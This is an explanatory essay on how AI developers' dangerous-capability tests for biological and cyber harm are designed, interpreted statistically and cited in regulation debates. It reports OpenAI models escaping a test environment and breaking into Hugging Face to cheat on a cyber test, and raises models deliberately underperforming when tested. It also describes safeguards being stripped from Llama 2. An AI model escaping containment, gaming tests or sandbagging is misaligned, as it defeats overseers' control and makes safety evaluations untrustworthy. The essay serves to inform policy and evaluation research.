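# How AI developers' tests of dangerous abilities are used to argue for regulation

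## What the tests measure and how a result becomes a case for regulation

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models before release to see whether they could cause serious harm, or help a person cause it, for example by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. Government bodies also run them, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as do independent organisations that get early access from developers. A developer usually publishes its results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. Legislators, officials, campaigners and the developers themselves cite these results when arguing for or against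 laws, export controls and limits on release.

A test result can become a case for regulation within days. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two days later members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) linked the bill to the incident in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models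 can do, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

How much of the case for such a law can a company's report carry? That depends partly on the kind of test behind it.

### Kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run and the furthest from real harm. The Virology Capabilities Test poses hard questions drawn from laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Testers can repeat a question set on every new model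 and compare the scores. But the questions give the model a problem that someone has already defined, and problems in a real laboratory are seldom so tidy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks built around images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question the model freely. SecureBio's virologists did this with several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to find out what it knew and whether it would answer high-risk questions. An expert can follow up on a partial answer, notice when a plausible answer is wrong, and pursue weaknesses that no prepared question covers. But the results depend heavily on who questions the model and for how long.

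A controlled uplift trial measures how much better people perform a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with a model than without it. The researchers decide at random who gets the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet. The other also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

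Trials done entirely on a computer have had very different results from lab trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, though on a small sample of 57 people. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. AI can evidently help a lot with written work and little or not at all in the lab, so a headline about "uplift" means little unless readers know which of the two the researchers measured.

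The nearest equivalent of the laboratory for cyberattacks is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. A range tests whether a model can link the stages of an attack, which isolated hacking puzzles do not. In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier systems could exploit flaws and extend a break-in but could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. That finding was out of date within months. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. Their cyber safeguards were disabled and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching.

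Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

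Cases of real misuse show directly that a harm can happen, without a test standing in for it. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely. But such cases have no comparison group, so outsiders cannot tell how far the same attackers would have got with other tools. Often only the developer has the full logs.

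### From a result to a rule

Someone who argues that the law should restrict a model because it did well on one of these tests must support five claims, each with its own evidence.

1. *The model passed the test.* This takes a record of the runs: which version of the model, which tools, how many attempts, and whether it could have cheated. Cheating is a live possibility. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to get information that helped them cheat on the test they were taking, so their scores on it would not have measured what OpenAI set out to measure (though the break-in itself was a rather convincing demonstration of hacking).

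2. *The test stands for the real task.* Here one has to compare performance on the test with performance under realistic conditions, as the laboratory trial did for biology questions. What the test must be like depends on the direction of the argument. Anyone arguing from a pass to danger needs a test so close to the real task that a model which passes could probably do the real thing. Anyone arguing from a failure to safety needs a test that a model must be able to pass before it could do harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a single unanticipated route to the harm breaks that second inference.

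3. *The ability adds marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what search engines, textbooks and other available models already allow. CSIS suggests asking who the attacker is, what that attacker already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. Good laboratory advice does not supply materials, for example. How much the remaining obstacles matter is in dispute: Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Even a clear uplift is not yet a quantity of risk. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift, if a repeat of the laboratory trial were to find one, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused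 outbreak. That is informed judgement, and nobody has measured it.

4. *Safeguards and other defences do not remove that risk.* Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep users from a model's harmful abilities, and testers have to examine them separately from the abilities. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in one of SecureBio's hazardous tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, explains why no single score will do: a knowledge score overstates the risk if the model refuses to share what it knows, and a refusal rate understates it if the few answers that get through are usable. Defences outside the model count as well. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares AI attackers on the same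 network with and without AI defenders.

5. *This particular rule would reduce the risk at acceptable cost.* The evidence here concerns the rule. Take a rule that restricts access to specialised biological AI tools. It would achieve less if a general-purpose model could rebuild such a tool from a published paper, a possibility that AISI set out to measure in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). On that test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards exceeded the published baselines in some cases, SecureBio reports. Costs include lost defence. After the July intrusion Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

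A test of a model directly supports only the claim that the model passed. A well-designed uplift trial also provides some evidence about marginal risk, and a range with defenders provides some about defences, but neither shows whether a given law would work. In the case of the "kill switch" bill, the July incident is very strong evidence of ability because the network was real, but it doesn't show whether a federal shutdown order would have helped. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI had noticed related activity earlier, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. If that is right, an agency with the power to order a shutdown would first have needed to hear about the problem, which supports compulsory incident reporting at least as much as a switch.

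### Why a failed test proves little

Opponents of a rule sometimes reply that the model failed the test, or that a trial found no effect. But it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions, while ruling the ability out requires testers to show that the model would fail under every set of conditions an attacker could arrange.

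Testers need many failed attempts to show that a model rarely succeeds at a task. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate consistent with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 50 attempts, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.058. A model that failed all 50 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of about 5.8%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 12 times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

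Clean results can still be informative about common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same kind of bound to argue that existing benchmarks are large enough for such harms, since a set of 520 prompts comfortably exceeds the 299 needed at a 1% rate. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rare harms. If the question is whether a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, Kaur calculates that 520 clean answers multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. At rates of around one in 100,000, even a benchmark of 100,000 prompts falls short of Kaur's standard. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related harms are that rare, only that nobody has ruled it out.

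Published findings often fail to meet even the easier targets. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. The laboratory trial with 153 novices has the same weakness, though its design was not at fault. So few people in either group finished that the data are compatible with any effect between cutting the completion rate to about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. The trial's finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that there was no uplift.

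This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. If they gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools, every run fails for the same reason, and a thousand runs provide little more information than ten. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can greatly change the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one set of hacking tasks. After a Google project built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper one. They add that a model might recognise a test and underperform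 on purpose.

Their position is less absolute for misuse by people. Testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the ability, and they may have versions of the model that attackers lack, such as one without safety training. Test results could therefore support a finding that the model is safe from misuse by amateurs. That finding would be much weaker for misuse by a state, and it would no longer hold if the model leaked or the developer published it for anyone to modify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

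A negative result also goes out of date as models improve. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, including some consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. So part of the barrier that had seemed to be a lack of manual skill was due to the quality of the models.

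Testers from outside the company also have limited access to the model and little time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box testers can only send requests and read the answers, grey-box testers can see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box testers have access to all of them and can retrain the model. Most outside testers get black-box access for days rather than weeks; AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who has only the public product can easily mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. SecureBio had better terms for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 18 days from first access to final report and a version without biological safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI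 asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that more time and information would also reduce false alarms, which gives critics of regulation a reason to want better access too.

### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Developers base their policies on tests of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart describe a basic procedure shared by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs stand-in tasks for each, and tries to get the model to perform them. A model that succeeds has reached a capability threshold, and the company must then add stronger safeguards, protect the model better against theft, or hold it back. Because tests cannot show the limits of a model's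 abilities, companies also watch for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and rely on the gap between the two for time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that both sets of abilities may appear together, with no gap guaranteed. A company can also apply the stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

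A developer's promise to test for dangerous abilities is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment in one developer's framework to have a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations ready by the time the developer deploys a model beyond the current frontier in coding. The review gave that framework 0% for evidence that its assurance processes would be sufficient.

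Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators examine the assumptions behind the tests as well as the scores. Developers would have to publish those assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and they would have to stop developing a high-risk system if the justification fell short. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions, such as the claim that testers have drawn out everything a model could do when acting on its own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly to a high-risk system would therefore have to halt its development regardless of the test results.

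## The bioweapons warnings of 2023 and 2024

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He based the warning on six months of tests that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. Amodei (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in making a biological weapon take specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. The experts tested whether AI models could supply this knowledge and found that the models of the day could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this finding that there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless suitable guardrails were in place.

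The extrapolation was based on growth in computing. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. He proposed multiplying these rates together, which gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. This figure measures growth in the inputs to a model. To predict from it that models would supply "all the missing pieces", one would have to know how many pieces each increase in inputs adds, and Anthropic published no curve showing this.

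Anthropic published little else about the study. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which came out the day after the hearing, is a short summary. Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model through an interface without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but frequently in some, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive, so readers saw no questions, scores or error counts, though Amodei offered senators a private briefing. The secrecy is defensible, because a list of the steps a model can fill in would help an attacker, but it meant that the public had to take the finding on trust.

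The summary's evidence on marginal risk is weaker than it first looks, because it rests on experts' judgement of a speedup that nobody had measured. Anthropic wrote that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, an effect it called "likely small today". It listed measuring the speedup against a search engine among the experiments still to do.

On this basis, Amodei asked the government to keep chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and trained models out of hostile hands. He also wanted new models to have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with national security risks such as the misuse of biology as the top priority. Four days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models. Amodei wanted a law that made testing compulsory and set a standard for passing,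 and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also asked for research funding, because the science of testing was so young, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the overseer. The biology study is most directly relevant to the request for testing. The case for controlling chips also depends on Amodei's claim that bad actors could build their own AI, steal it or adapt an open model.

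Reuters reported the reaction in its headline, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes the spoken forecast, which lacks the written version's proviso about guardrails. Without that proviso, a forecast about unprotected models sounds like a forecast about what will happen in the world.

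### Two exercises at MIT

A month before the hearing, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and pointed the groups to published methods and commercial suppliers. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic agents, chatbots would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

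That conclusion went far beyond the exercise. Every group had chatbots, so there was no comparison group with only a search engine, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues themselves called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They recommended that outside specialists evaluate any model larger than GPT-3 before the public got access, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. The case for DNA screening hardly depends on the exercise, since screening would also stop an attacker who had learned everything from a textbook.

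The second exercise, in October 2023, was about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter it. For the paper *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as openly malicious users and spend one to three hours questioning two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The version with its safety training intact almost always refused. Other developers had removed the safety training from the second version for about $200, and it nearly always tried to help. None of the participants got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

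This is strong evidence about safeguards, since anyone with a few hundred dollars could remove them from an open model and Meta could do nothing about it afterwards. But it is very weak evidence about marginal risk, because the experiment compared two versions of a model. Gopal and colleagues did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker and easier to understand. That may well be true, but the experiment had no group with only a search engine, which would have shown how much quicker.

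Gopal and colleagues wanted developers to be liable, and insured, for catastrophic damage that anyone caused with models whose weights the developers had released or failed to protect. In *Propaganda or Science*, a critic then examined the biological evidence cited in a policy paper on open models, which the critic read as arguing for a ban. The critic said the best evidence was a set of statements from Anthropic based on data that no outsider could see, and the rest amounted to one "experiment" without a control group. Both complaints were fair, and they show that the case for restricting open models was unproven, but not that such models were safe.

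### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main requirement for developers, as summarised in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), was to test whether the most advanced systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and to report the findings to the federal government. Developers did not have to publish the findings. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order also required the Department of Commerce to prepare a report for the president on the benefits and risks of open models.

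The order came three months after Amodei's testimony, but the testimony may not have prompted it. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March. The order required less than Amodei had asked for, since it did not make release depend on passing a test. This fit the evidence better, because not knowing whether a model adds to the risk is a good reason to make its developer find out and tell the government, but a much weaker reason to forbid its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

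### The first controlled comparisons

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study with the comparison group that the earlier work had lacked.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each. RAND did not name the chatbots, which dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), argued over their differences and scored the plans again.

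The final "viability" score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, √(biological × operational), so that a team could not make up for very poor biology with good logistics. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. No plan was rated satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two, which knew little about biology or chatbots, had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The third, made up of chatbot experts, scored highest, at 5.24, but fewer experts scored its plan, and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed that team's biology score to diligent reading of scientific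 papers. A team's membership seems to have affected its score more than access to a chatbot did.

One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The study therefore can't show how much help that chatbot would have given without its safeguards, which complicates any use of the result in the debate over open models.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) avoided this problem for half of its 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions. The students assigned GPT-4 got the standard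 version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards.

Each participant worked alone, for up to five hours, on five tasks that covered the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the written answers out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, while completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. Participants with GPT-4 did not finish noticeably faster. On two tasks, the students with GPT-4 did as well as the biologists without it. OpenAI called the overall effect "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

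Both studies assessed only written plans and answers. Mouton and colleagues noted that real attacks with biological weapons are very rare, accounting for 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years (about 0.017%, though their report gives 0.0001%). OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, and inferred that a lack of laboratory access and skill was more likely to hold attackers back.

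### What "no significant difference" means

RAND's comparison had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance variation between teams would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 64% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to believe that the chatbots helped or hindered, though, as with the later laboratory trial, a real effect remains possible. RAND's 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better.

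That interval rules out a large average improvement, at least for these chatbots and teams like these. An improvement of 0.8 would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, still far below the 7 at which plans began to count as satisfactory. A smaller benefit remains possible, and an average does not show whether a rare group could succeed. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's broader claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the study had examined only planning. He added that differences of the same size could have been significant in either study with many more participants.

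The argument over OpenAI's study was about its correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, for each task and each kind of participant. Making more comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.005. None of the differences between the groups met the corrected threshold. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction.

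Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote showed that the result was significant. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search for an effect across many unrelated comparisons, while OpenAI had one question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that on all five tasks, more biologists reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. The chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32, so the result was significant by that crude measure too. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

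Marcus is right about the main point, but two of these supporting arguments are weaker than they look. The same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so the results are not independent in the way that separate coin flips are. If the stronger biologists happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 group, all five results would lean the same way. As for the four-against-one split, if five people were going to reach the high score whatever they used, random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

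The test of total accuracy is the better argument. Its strength depends on whether OpenAI chose that test before looking at the data, because the correction guards against choosing one afterwards. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance, which would have settled the question.

OpenAI's own reasoning also counts against the correction. It had designed the study as a possible "tripwire" for danger, and it wrote that missing a risk in such work could be far worse than raising a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss. OpenAI also acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, so "at most" is the least secure part of "at most a mild uplift". A fair reading is that GPT-4 without safeguards probably helped experts write somewhat better answers. It remained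 unknown how much that would have helped anyone build a weapon.

### The argument over open models

In a paper published the month after the two studies, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who warns about open models should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, and then show what risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and six fell short of this standard. They faulted the hackathon on Llama 2 for not comparing the model with the internet, and they cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to dangerous information. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and that the framework does not settle whether to release a model. Some of them worked for companies with a stake in openness, including Meta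 and Hugging Face, just as Anthropic had a stake in rules for a market in which it sold a closed model.

The January studies support the case for open models less than this suggests. RAND tested chatbots with their safeguards on, but users of an open model can remove them. The closest equivalent to an open model in either study was the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave to the biologists in its study, and the larger gains appeared with that version. A developer can also withdraw a closed model when a new danger is discovered, but copies of published weights stay in circulation while people find better ways to use them.

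The two sides were closer on the models of 2023 than they sounded. Gopal and colleagues conceded that current models had arguably not reached the point at which open release did more harm than good, but were certain that future ones would. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as abilities grew, and wanted evidence at each stage. They mainly disagreed over who had to prove what before the next release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a difficulty for Kapoor and colleagues' approach. If each new model adds only slightly to the risk from earlier technology, every release can look acceptable while the total risk grows without limit. A regulator who uses marginal risk would need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI, as well as with the models already available.

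### Judging the forecast

Amodei's two to three years ran out between July 2025 and July 2026. The rest of the forecast is harder to score.

The forecast was about what models could do if guardrails were missing, so testing it requires a model with its safeguards off. Refusals by commercial models would not refute it. The absence of an AI-assisted attack would not refute it either, because people who want to attack may still lack materials or skill.

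Testing Anthropic's forecast about "all the missing pieces" requires a list of those pieces. A fair test would specify in advance which steps need knowledge that a search cannot supply, and how accurate the answer to each must be. The model would then have to meet that standard on every step, repeatedly, because in 2023 models' answers had been unreliable as well as incomplete. High scores on separate questions would not be enough. If a plan has ten such steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Anthropic never published its list of steps, so outsiders can only score the forecast against a list of their own.

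Amodei went on to say that such models could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack. Because this claim is about what people could do, testing it requires an uplift trial with realistic tasks and a model without safeguards. His first claim could come true without this one if hands-on skill remained the obstacle.

Amodei did not attach a number to "substantial risk". The ability's failure to arrive would count heavily against him if he meant 80%, but would not discredit him if he meant 20%. Given the stakes, even 20% might justify compulsory testing, but a legislator deciding whether to accept a substantial slowdown in AI development would have wanted to know which he meant.

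Early verdicts on the forecast depended on the standard used. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, gave novices some uplift in planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. That falls short of supplying all the missing pieces. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If correct, that would come close to fulfilling the forecast.

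## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: when danger cannot be ruled out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below that threshold, and it could not show this for Opus 4.

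Anthropic had released its earlier models under ASL-2, which relied mainly on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added automatic filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The filters cover a narrow class of weapons-related information. They are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards across many requests and could help an attacker from start to finish. Anthropic wanted practice running the protections before a model clearly needed them, and said it might lift them if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

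### The trial behind the decision

The test closest to the feared harm was an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Resources | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
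|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Under Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for ASL-3.

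That was reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic did not explain what its "±" means, but if it is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true value could easily have been above 2.8.

The upper cut-off is harder to defend. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, noticed that five times the internet group's score of 25% is 125%. The alternative criterion, 80 percentage points above that score, is also over 100%, at 105%. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. If scores stopped at 100%, no model could have reached either mark in this trial.

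A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

The other biology tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and one above 80% as ruling it in. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it did better than experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors in other parts that would have stopped many attackers.

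Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable model released with Opus 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks. These scores fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic weighed them against the other results, including the lower ratio in the planning trial, and still released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight developers and concluded that none of the tests gave strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests did not rule this out. They also noted that a developer has a reason to under-report such abilities, since safeguards interfere with its product. Anthropic had at least released enough information for outsiders to criticise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025)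 compared seven companies that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### OpenAI's "High" classification

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for a user, and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do this.

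OpenAI had no new trial with novices, so it argued from the trend. Its previous models had been on the cusp of High, and several increases that each look minor can together take a model past a threshold. The latest increase was small. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. It scored best of the models tested at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. An independent review, *ChatGPT Agent*, concluded that the system performed much like o3.

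It seems odd that only the agent needed the extra safeguards if it was barely better than o3. OpenAI's argument implies that o3 was already so close to the threshold that the tests could hardly show which side it was on. When abilities improve gradually, any threshold will separate two similar models, and the alternative is to have no threshold. But no test result marked the point where the safeguards became necessary, so OpenAI chose when to add them.

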